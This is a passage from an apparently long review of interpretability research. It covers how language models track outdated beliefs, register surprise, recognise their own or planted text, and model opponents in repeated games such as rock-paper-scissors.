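A correlation shows that the same heads matter, but they could still carry a different signal in each task. Sahin and colleagues therefore took the difference between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task and used it as a direction to steer the model in another. In belief stories, the direction from photographs shifted the model's preference by 23.2 logits more than a random push did, compared with 20.9 for the direction from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from code. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The table gives each effect as a percentage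 of that of the task's own direction.

| Task steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph stories | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The top row is good evidence for a shared signal. Sahin and colleagues estimated each task's direction from the same prompts they tested it on, which should have favoured the belief direction, but the photograph direction still did slightly better. The other rows show only partial sharing, perhaps partly because the researchers steered the 22 heads that mattered most for belief stories.

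The signal might have reflected only position. In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that signaled "use the first location" would look just like one that signaled "this belief is out of date". In code, the researchers could vary the positions independently. The heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) than with any measure of position (0.21 or less). Copying a head's output still changed the answer when the correct value was at the same position in both programs.

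In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found similar sharing with other materials and smaller models. The alternative to reality could be a belief, a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They trained a router on one kind of context and tested it on the others. A score of 0 meant it did no better than a random slice, and 1 meant it did as well as a router trained on the tested context. The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. They had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, so Qwen and Falcon only just passed. Belief was no more separate from hypothetical situations than other kinds of context were from each other. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well, so paintings were, if anything, the most separate.

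### Is it a representation of a mind?

These models may have no representation of Anna's mind, only a general way of keeping an old version of something apart from the current one. Photographs and Python lists have no beliefs, so if the models use the same signal for them as for Anna, the signal means only that a version is out of date, and "Anna is mistaken" is a reader's interpretation of it.

Neuroscientists use the same comparison to look for brain areas dedicated to thinking about minds. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and is usually interpreted as part of a system for reasoning about mental states. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found do not respond more to false beliefs.

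One reply is that a general-purpose part can still help to represent a mental state. A spreadsheet uses the same addition for wages and rainfall, but the sum of the wages column still represents total wages because of what went into it and how someone uses the result. Likewise, the divergence signal can help to represent Anna's belief if the rest of the system ties it to Anna and uses it to predict where she will look. The working definition doesn't require the parts of a representation to be used only for representing minds.

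The reply works only if the parts are taken together. The divergence signal alone can't represent Anna's belief, because it would be the same whether she had left her keys in a drawer or on a shelf. The value slot can hold "drawer" but not whose belief that is, and the labels in a lookback supply Anna's name. Together, the three parts could encode what Anna believes, keep it apart from the facts and produce a prediction about her, which would meet the definition.

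The connections between these parts are still partly conjecture. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model fetches the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't run the test that would show whether they are the same. All three groups studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so it should be possible to trace the whole process in a single model.

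Models may also have components more specific to reasoning about minds that these experiments missed. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used the neuroscientists' approach of looking for units whose activity differed between stories that require reasoning about minds and control stories that don't. With 100 new stories for each condition, they found causal evidence for such units, where an earlier study with very little material had found no strong evidence. This is compatible with what Sahin and colleagues found, since a model could combine a general signal of divergence with other units that respond mainly to people. Sahin and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out circuits specific to belief.

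*Mechanist* (2026) uses the name "belief heads" for heads in the Pythia models that matter for two kinds of belief task, and it reports similar heads in OLMo. Disabling them damaged the corresponding ability, and their importance grew along with that ability during pretraining. This is good evidence that the models use these heads for belief tasks, but it doesn't show that the heads are specific to belief. Sahin and colleagues' divergence heads would also have looked like belief heads if the tests had included only stories about people.

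The stronger argument for the deflationary reading is about what nobody has tested. An outdated photograph doesn't want anything or act on what it shows, whereas Anna goes to the drawer because she thinks her keys are there and wants them. Sahin and colleagues asked where Alice would go, but they never varied her wish to find the truck. They leave open whether the same heads help with desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs. They also haven't tested whether the signal can distinguish Alice's outdated information from Bob's, which modeling several people would require. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, no one has yet intervened on a model's representation of another agent's beliefs while the model and the agent were interacting.

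Sahin and colleagues don't claim to have shown whether models reason about minds. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues warn against treating lookbacks as evidence of conscious reasoning.

Divergence in these experiments is always a gap between the world and what a character believes or a photograph or list records about it. It doesn't involve the model's own predictions. The story about the truck gives the model both locations and stops before Alice goes anywhere, so no prediction about her has failed. Suppose the story continued and Alice drove straight to Juniper Lane. The model would have treated her belief as out of date and predicted Elm Avenue, so her choice would be a surprise, and perhaps a sign that someone had told her about the move. To notice the failed prediction, the model would have to compare it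 with what she did, whereas the divergence heads compare her belief with the truck's actual location.

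## How a model registers text it did not expect

If a model predicts that Alice will drive to Elm Avenue and she drives straight to Juniper Lane instead, the word "Juniper" has a high surprisal. The internal signal that Asvin and Lindsey found, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B, may be a trace of this mismatch.

### Finding the signal

Researchers recorded a language model's activations at layer 21 of 80 for each token it read, and calculated how surprising the token was given the model's own prediction. They sorted the activations into bins, from least to most surprising, and averaged each bin. The averages lay in order along a curve, so activations at unlikely tokens differ from those at likely ones in a consistent way. This held both for the base model reading web text and for the post-trained model reading its own replies.

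They then tested whether the model uses this difference. In layers 0 to 39, they added half the difference between one bin's average and the overall average to the activations. Pushing towards the high-surprise bins raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards the low-surprise bins lowered it. The shifts were roughly as large as the differences in surprisal between the bins. When they steered along the activations that tracked entropy instead, over a range of 0.93 nats, the model's entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. (A nat is the unit of surprisal and entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

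A large push in almost any direction might confuse a model and make its predictions less certain, and Asvin and Lindsey don't report a comparison with random directions. But pushes towards low surprise made the predictions more certain, which general confusion wouldn't explain.

Exactly what the signal measures is less clear. At layer 21, the model can't use the forecast it has just made, because attention in any layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, and the forecast comes out of the last layer. The signal must therefore depend on an unfinished version of the forecast or on a stand-in for it. The stand-in could be how rare a word is in general, since unlikely words are often rare and the averages don't separate the two. A model that reacted only to rare words would miss many of the surprises that matter in conversation, such as a plain "no" from someone who always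 says yes.

### How surprise changes the next forecast

In the same study, Asvin and Lindsey measured the effect of surprise without changing the activations. They fixed a context, added one token from the model's forecast, and recorded the entropy of the next forecast. They repeated this with tokens at twenty ranks, from the most probable downwards. Because the context stayed the same, only the added token could explain the differences in entropy.

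Write H for the entropy before the token, S for the token's surprisal and H′ for the entropy afterwards. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

The fraction on the right is excess surprise divided by the entropy the model started with. The slope a was similar in all three settings tested: the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply, the post-trained model reading web text, and the base model reading the same web text. The intercept β, the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as the model expected, was strongly negative in chat and close to zero on web text for both models.

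The table illustrates this with invented values: a starting entropy of 2 nats, a slope of 0.2, and an intercept of −0.5 in chat and 0 on web text.

| Surprisal of the token (nats) | Entropy afterwards, web text | Entropy afterwards, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (less than expected) | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 (as expected) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 (more than expected) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

On web text, the model's uncertainty rises only after a token that was more surprising than it expected. In chat, its uncertainty falls after most tokens, but falls less after a surprising one.

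The difference in the intercept may not be entirely due to the chat format. Every chat measurement added the first token of a reply, and the first word of an answer often determines how the sentence continues. The web measurements had no such fixed position. The fit also needs caution because both sides of the equation are divided by H. When H is small, both fractions tend to be large, which can make them correlate even if surprise has little effect. The steering results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that surprise causes the change.

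The base model has this link too, so post-training doesn't create it. When Asvin and Lindsey had the base model write at a low temperature, so that it mostly chose probable tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. Each unsurprising token made the model a little more certain of the next one. At a high temperature, its entropy rose.

Apart from the prompts, the web passages are the only human-written text the study used in these tests. No one has yet looked for the signal at the words of a person's chat message, but the web results make it likely that it appears there too.

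### The model's own text

Post-trained models are far more certain of the next token when they continue their own replies than when they read other text. In one comparison, half of Llama-3.1-70B's next-token predictions while it wrote its own chat replies had an entropy below 0.02 nats, which means the model was practically sure of the next token. On web text, the median entropy was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

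Those two sets of text differ in author, format and subject, so Asvin and Lindsey also ran a fairer comparison. Five models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. For Llama, this was true whether the answer appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or with no chat markers, though the gap was widest in the assistant turn. The base version of Llama did not have its lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

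The advantage grew with model size, from almost nothing in models with about 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The two medians differ by 1.72 nats, so most of that gap probably comes from chat formatting and the kind of text rather than from who wrote it.

In Olmo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the advantage first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations. The base model had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. The fine-tuned model had lower entropy on its own text in assistant turns, but higher entropy on it in user turns or without chat markers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the advantage to all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

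The first two of these stages train a model on existing text, so it can acquire the advantage without training on its own output. Asvin and Lindsey suggest that the advantage could reinforce itself. Training makes the model more confident in assistant turns, its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and the link between surprise and entropy makes it more confident still. They call the result implicit recognition. The term is too strong, because a model could be more certain on familiar text without any internal state that marks the text as its own.

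The activations give some support to the stronger reading. Asvin and Lindsey had the same post-trained model read conversations with assistant turns that either it or a small Qwen model had written. The directions that tracked surprise and entropy on its own turns were nearly unrelated to those that tracked them on Qwen's. On web text, most of the post-trained model's directions still resembled the base model's. So the model apparently still uses the signal it learned in pretraining when it reads other people's text, but uses different directions for its own.

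The study is limited as evidence about people because, in the conversations that compared user turns with assistant turns, the user was Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The higher entropy on user turns therefore shows how large models respond to a small model's messages, which may be odder or duller than a person's. Apart from Olmo 3, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the conversations were simple questions and answers. Agents now spend much of their time processing files and tool results mixed in with their own text, and nobody knows how the signal behaves in that setting.

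### An opening the model did not choose

A model can also encounter unexpected text in its own reply. Developers can write the first words and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Asvin and Lindsey prefilled openings such as "Haggis is" after either a request to describe haggis or a request to think of a food. Post-trained models usually settle on a particular food before they begin to answer the second request, so "Haggis is" conflicts with what the model was about to write.

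The paper is inconsistent about the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer. One sentence in the main text says entropy was higher after the prompt about haggis, where the opening fitted, but the figure caption says the opposite for all eight topics. The abstract, the discussion and the section's overall argument agree with the caption, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake. An opening that conflicts with the post-trained model's plan leaves it less certain for the rest of the answer. Such an opening made the base model more certain, perhaps because it had no plan and the opening narrowed the possible answers.

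The model can also report that an opening isn't its own. Replacing the stored activations for the prompt caused the false alarm in the earlier haggis example, and it could also hide a real planted opening. On five topics with planted openings, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers made the stored plan match the opening, the probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

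The change also worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to assess that answer. The model therefore makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. Its lower entropy on its own text, by contrast, is present at every token, whether or not anyone asks for a verdict.

Asvin and Lindsey then split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the surprise and entropy directions and a part that didn't. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. At least for planted openings, this one model therefore doesn't use the surprise signal when it explicitly judges that text was not its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar process, in which models distinguish intended from unintended outputs by checking their earlier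 intentions against the text they produced.

### Text that is easy to predict but not the model's own

A model never meant to write the user's message, so the message cannot conflict with a plan. Asvin G., also first author on the earlier study, followed it up with *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), which tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could judge who wrote a text that appeared outside its own turn. The model read a short text and answered "Me" or "Someone else".

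The model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence news summaries and close to zero for summaries by people. The probability was also close to zero for famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, which the model had memorised and predicted with very low entropy. The model was therefore not simply answering "Me" for any text that was easy to predict.

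The model claimed summaries by its base version nearly as often as its own. Its "Me" therefore seems to mean that it could have written the text, not that it has any record of writing it. The famous passages are a special case, because a model that recognises Shakespeare has already identified the author. They show that low surprise isn't enough for the model to claim a text, but it could still be one of several cues.

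To see how these cues combine, Asvin G. had the model play 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and summarise 30 news articles as each one. The model then judged whether it had written each summary, once as each character and once as the ordinary Assistant. Each character claimed its own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no other judge claimed them as often.

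As a pirate, the model wrongly identified the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it wrongly identified the pirate's as its own with a probability of only 0.30. Any rule based on how similar two characters sound would make these probabilities equal.

When the Assistant was the judge, a simple comparison predicted the answers well. Let H(judge) be the model's average entropy when it reads a text as the judge, and H(writer) its average entropy when it reads the same text as the character who wrote it. The larger the gap H(judge) − H(writer), the less often the Assistant claimed the text (correlation −0.81 across the 22 characters). The same comparison failed when the judge was a distinctive character such as the pirate. A different gap predicted those answers better:

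H(Assistant) − H(judge).

When the model played a pirate, it tended to claim it had written a text if the text was more predictable to it as a pirate than as the Assistant. Asvin G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best comparisons. The comparison resembles a test between two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "my usual self wrote this". But this is only a correlation, and it only moderately predicted the answers of judges left out of the fit (correlation 0.47).

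The failed comparison matters for whether the model can represent other minds. A reader who worked out who had written a text would compare their own voice with that writer's. When the model played a pirate or a dragon, its answers instead followed a comparison between that character and the model's default, neither of which is the writer.

These experiments also complicate the claim that explicit judgements bypass surprise and entropy. In 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people, Asvin G. steered along a direction that tracked entropy in the first 29 layers. At one extreme the model said it had written almost all of the summaries (0.99), and at the other almost none (0.05). Steering had the same effect on both kinds of summary, so it changed how likely the model was to answer "Me" without making it better at telling them apart. The effect came mainly from steering the tokens before the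 summary. When Asvin G. steered only the summary's own tokens, in either direction, the model never said it had written a person's summary.

Both results may be right, because the tasks differ. A model can detect a planted opening by checking the text against its plan for the answer. It has no such plan when it judges a summary in someone else's message, so it may rely more on how predictable the surrounding text has been.

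### What the activations contain and what the model reports

Earlier research found that models' judgements of authorship don't closely follow surprise. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed a small model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. It could tell its own texts from a person's, while the base version could not. Its own texts were less surprising than people's, as measured by perplexity, but its choices hardly correlated with perplexity (0.16 at most), and it usually did worse than it would have by relying on perplexity alone.

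They also found a direction in the activations that controlled the answer. Shifting the activations along it in layers 14 to 16 made the model claim any text as its own, and shifting them the opposite way made it disown any text. Changing the activations only at the text being judged, and not at the answer, also had a strong effect.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared activations directly with perplexity. They had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then used a linear probe on the models' activations to distinguish these summaries from ones written by journalists. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random model summary as more model-like than a random journalist's summary, so guessing would give 50%.

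| What the model read | Probe on activations | Perplexity alone |
|---|---|---|
| The article prompt and the summary | 99.8–100% | 97.1–99.7% |
| Only the summary | 98.6–99.99% | 32–52% |

When the model is given the article, its own summary has much lower perplexity (average surprise) than the journalist's, and perplexity distinguishes the two almost as well as the probe does. Without the article, perplexity does no better than guessing, and for one model it does worse. The probe performs almost as well without the article as with it, so it must be using something other than perplexity.

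The probe's success doesn't show that the activations mark the summaries as the model's own. Ardoin and colleagues compared each model only with journalists in this test, so the probe may have learned to tell AI writing from human writing in general, or even to recognize the BBC's house style. As with any probe, the model may never use the information the probe detects.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) addresses that second problem. It tested whether six open models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, could tell German texts by people from German texts by AI. One set of texts was short chat messages written by students or by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Probes on the models' activations typically ranked the AI message as more AI-like in about 83% of pairs, but the models' own answers were often worse than guessing. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B gave "AI" higher log odds for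 the AI message in only about 28% of pairs.

A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain a score below 50%, because it would affect both messages in a pair equally. The model must have treated some signs of human writing as signs of AI writing, or vice versa. For example, several post-trained models took long words and many nouns as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

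Post-training made the answers worse on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% of pairs to about 40%. The effect varied a lot between models and types of text, and in 4 of the 18 comparisons the answers improved. In most models with published intermediate versions, the change came when developers fine-tuned them on example conversations.

Saying that the models "represented" AI authorship is a weaker claim than it sounds, since their activations contained the information partly because the words did. A simple classifier that only counted words ranked about 89% of the pairs of chat messages correctly, better than the probes on the models. The models also had no single direction for AI authorship. Probes trained on newspaper articles tended to rank the chat messages backwards, so a property that marks AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. When Laubrock trained a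 model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, its answers improved on newspapers and textbooks but became reversed on the chats.

Models have shown similar failures in recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and many hardly ever identified a text as their own.

The newest models have largely closed this gap, at least for longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 72 models on the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon mistook only 1 of 9,687 human-written English texts for AI writing.

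Misreporting therefore isn't a permanent feature of language models. It may still occur with chat messages, which are much shorter than these documents (751 words on average). GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own German chat messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Both are only slightly older than the models that did well.

### Whose words they were

In a real conversation, a model rarely has to infer from the style who wrote a message, because the chat template labels each message with its author's role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of that label by putting the same text into an assistant turn, a user turn or a system message in 25 open models. The text didn't have to be the model's own.

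In 13 of the models, the activations clearly differed between the assistant version and the other two. Seven of those 13 could also report which messages were theirs, and no model without this clear difference could do so. For example, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in an assistant turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these seven models, replacing eight directions in each layer with their values from the user version. After the edit, the models claimed their own messages at a rate of 0.07 or less. The opposite edit made every model claim some of the user's messages, although in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap. The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game where a message said its writer had chosen the secret number, editing the mark could change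 whether the model acted as the chooser or the guesser.

This is stronger causal evidence than that for recognition by style, and it covers recent models. But the mark mostly distinguishes the model from everyone else. Among the models that recognised their own messages, moving a text from the user's turn to the assistant's changed the next-token predictions about five times as much, at the median, as moving it to the system message. If the user and the operator look so alike by this measure, the mark can't do much to distinguish one user from another.

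Models can sometimes identify a particular person from their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authors had never been made public. With no list of candidates, it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. But success depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to name the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. Most people who message a chat model are similarly unfamiliar to it.

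Naming a writer is also different from registering that the writer did something unexpected. Desai and colleagues scored the models' answers about who had written a text but did not examine surprise. A model could identify a reviewer by a favourite phrase that it had predicted with high probability, or assign a very low probability to a stranger's remark without being able to identify the stranger.

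The surprise signal that Asvin and Lindsey found can't be used to answer this question, because they averaged activations over many tokens from many texts, which cancels out whatever was specific to one writer. The resulting direction is the same for a misprint on a web page as for a friend's change of mind. Other activations at the same token could still record who the surprise was about. The labels that tie characters to their beliefs in short stories show that models can keep track of people this way, but nobody has tested whether those labels are connected to the surprise signal.

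Suppose Dana and Omar are planning a dinner with a chat model. Dana has turned down every meat dish, and then she orders the steak. The evidence so far suggests that "steak" would leave a trace of surprise in the model, that the model would be less certain about the next few words, and that it would treat the message as written by someone other than itself. If it also attributed the surprising order to Dana, it should become less certain about what she will order next time, while its predictions for Omar stay the same. Asvin and Lindsey measured how surprise affects a model's uncertainty about the text that follows, regardless of who is speaking, so we can't tell from their results whether a model distinguishes between speakers in this way.

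## Whether models revise their predictions of a particular person or opponent

If a person's behavior surprises a model, the model should change what it expects of that person. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks chat models don't do this. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about whether language models are a dead end, he claimed that a model has no prediction of how a person will respond to what it says. Patel answered that you can ask it for one. Sutton agreed that it would reply, but said it has "no prediction in the substantive sense", because whatever happens won't surprise it or make it change.

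That answer combines three claims: the model makes no prediction, nothing surprises it, and it doesn't change.

Patel pointed out that these models predict the next token. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, the thing the model should say, and not what the world will do in response. That fairly describes the assistant's own turn, but the same network can also predict every word of the user's turn, which it doesn't choose. Sutton's argument is stronger when applied to training, since post-training usually doesn't penalise a model for predicting users badly. The internal signal that Asvin and Lindsey found is a partial answer to his point about surprise.

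A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but each new message joins the input and can change the model's later predictions, which is called in-context learning. A developer can also store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Only further training changes the weights, and chat models don't normally train while they talk to people. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel agrees with Sutton on this last point but argues that in-context learning already resembles the continual learning Sutton wants.

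In the interview, Patel gave the example of a model that starts on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong and tries another. This is weak evidence that models revise their predictions of others, because the model is correcting its own plan rather than responding to someone else's unexpected behavior. A better test would use an opponent whose habits the model can learn only by watching.

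### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. They measure literal theory of mind (predicting others) by the share of wrong predictions, and functional theory of mind (adapting to them) by regret:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where r*ₜ is what the best possible response to this opponent would have earned in round t, and rₜ is what the model earned.

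Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages a regret of 1 per round. The middle column of the table gives the regret of an imaginary player who always made the best response to the model's stated predictions.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
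|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B (base) | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The base Llama model predicted nearly every move its opponent made in rock-paper-scissors, but it played almost as badly as a player choosing at random. The predictions aren't very impressive in themselves, because a text predictor that has seen "Rock" fifty times in a list will write "Rock" again without any idea of an opponent. To choose paper, the model has to use its prediction to work out which move wins.

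Better predictions alone don't fix this. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.24 per round. A prompt stressing that it should maximise its reward lowered its regret to 0.15, which was still higher than that of a program that had to learn everything from scratch.

The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, shows the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly but was often wrong when asked what the opponent would do. Its good play can't have come from those stated predictions, so a model's forecasts can understate what it takes into account as well as overstate it. Its success was also narrow, as its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents whose moves depended on the model's previous move.

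*Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap, and newer models still have one. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated household where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when all of them had full information. On the harder half of these tasks, none of seven frontier models completed the same task in all three attempts, though the models correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew.

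That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 45% is an average over single attempts. Measured the same way, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of the harder tasks and passed the questions 63.3% of the time. On the easier half, it completed 39.2% of the tasks and passed the questions 27.5% of the time. A model can do better at answering questions than at acting, or the reverse, as the two kinds of model did in rock-paper-scissors.

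### Finding the rule

An opponent that always plays rock is too easy to be a test of learning. A better one follows a hidden rule and sometimes breaks it. Suppose a win is worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play then earns (3 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0.67 points per round. If a bot follows its rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two moves, a player who has found the rule earns

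0.90 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.65.

Even this player loses or ties one round in ten. Each time the bot breaks its rule, the move has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, compared with the 0.57 bits the player expects on average. The player should still predict from the rule, because the surprise comes from irreducible uncertainty and not from an error in its model of the bot.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used these payoffs in 300-round games. They took records of 411 people playing against 15 bots and had four models play 20 games against each bot, with instructions based on those the people had received. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

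Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the fixed-rule bots more often than people did, mainly because they found the rules sooner. People who kept playing ended up with similar win rates. Against the three most complex bots, people did no better than chance. The three stronger models did better against two of them, but neither people nor models could exploit the most complex one. The open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use a long history.

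These models learned to beat a particular opponent even though their weights were fixed, so Sutton's claim that models won't change because of what happens is wrong about them, at least within a game. The ability is fairly recent. In a 2024 study that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance in 10-round games, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Each program had to predict a player's next move while staying simple. The program for people counted how often the opponent had made each move. Gemini's counted moves separately for each possible previous move, and GPT 5.1's used an even larger table of counts. These programs describe the players' behaviour and may not match what goes on inside them. If they are roughly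 right, the models won by keeping better statistics. A player using such a table can adapt to an opponent without attributing beliefs to it, and the bots in these games had no beliefs.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, built an agent that learns explicitly from failed predictions. They tested it on seven of the fixed-rule bots, against which people won 58–67% of rounds when the rule was simple and 34% when it was hardest. GPT-4o proposes rules in words, such as "the opponent plays what beats my last move", and uses each promising rule to predict the next move. The agent then updates the rule's value V:

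V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. When a rule's value passes 0.7, the agent plays by it and stops proposing new ones.

The agent won 74–77% of rounds against most bots with simple rules, while GPT-4o without these steps mostly did no better than chance. Given a description of the opponent's strategy, the agent won more than 80% against six of the seven bots. It had more trouble coming up with the right rule than testing rules or acting on them. When a bot copied the player's last move, a pattern people notice easily, GPT-4o often inferred that the bot was trying to beat that move.

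The update formula also makes the agent overreact to the bot's lapses. One wrong prediction lowers a correct rule's value from the maximum of 1 to 0.4, well under the threshold. The agent then goes back to proposing new rules until two more correct predictions restore the old one. This happens in about one round in ten, which may partly explain why the agent fell short of the 90% that was possible.

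### An opponent with no rule

A player should also be able to conclude that the opponent follows no rule. Suppose the player is comparing one rule with the possibility that the opponent is random. A move that fits the rule has a probability of 0.9 if the rule is true and one third if the opponent is random, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 2.7. A move that breaks the rule has a probability of 0.05 if the rule is true and one third if the opponent is random, so it multiplies the odds by 0.15. Ten rounds against an opponent who follows the rule with one lapse raise the odds by a factor of about 1,100, while nine rounds against a random opponent whose moves fit the rule three times by chance lower them by a factor of about 4,500.

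When there are many possible rules, some will fit a short random sequence by luck. There are 19,683 rules that base the next move on both players' last moves (three choices for each of nine situations). But over 300 random rounds, each situation comes up about 33 times, and no such rule will come close to 90% accuracy. Longer and stranger rules are always possible. A player should stop looking when the chance of finding one that works, multiplied by the roughly 2 points per round it would be worth, no longer justifies the effort.

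A player's score can't show whether it has given up looking for patterns, because every way of playing earns 0.67 per round against a random opponent, but its forecasts can. If it has given up, its forecasts should settle at one third for each move, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. Every move then also has a surprisal of 1.58 bits, so excess surprise is zero. A player that keeps seeing patterns will make confident forecasts, and its average surprisal will stay above the entropy of those forecasts.

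None of the studies here ran this test properly. Wang and colleagues' bots could all be exploited, so none was random. The agent that Cross and colleagues built could hardly pass the test. The theory that the opponent is random would be right only a third of the time, so its value would stay around −0.33, while any false rule could exceed the threshold after a short lucky run. If the agent instead scored the probabilities each theory gives, as the odds calculation does, the theory that the opponent is random could then score highest.

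*Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) came closest to testing this, because its models watched a game and forecast it without playing. After each round of a 200-round match, the model had to pick each player's strategy from a list of 19. The table gives the share of rounds in which it identified both strategies correctly.

| Model | Biased player against one who always plays paper | Two players with different biases | Random player against one who counters the last move |
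|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the match between the two biased players, o3's forecasts became accurate after about 40–60 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini is a fair example of what Sutton describes.

The last column doesn't provide the missing test. Its heading follows Wang and Liu's label for the match, but they describe the supposedly random player as choosing paper half the time and rock only a sixth of the time. Models also had to identify both players to get credit. If the first player really was random, the second, who countered its last move, would also have made each move about equally often. A model could have recognised the random player and still failed by taking the other for random too.

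### What the model has worked out and what it does

A model can make wrong moves because it failed to learn about its opponent or because it failed to use what it had learned, and the moves alone don't show which. To tell these apart, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, each player repeatedly chooses A or B, and the opponent has a fixed but hidden tendency to choose one or the other. The researchers trained probes to read this tendency from the model's activations just before it moved, and they also asked the model about it directly.

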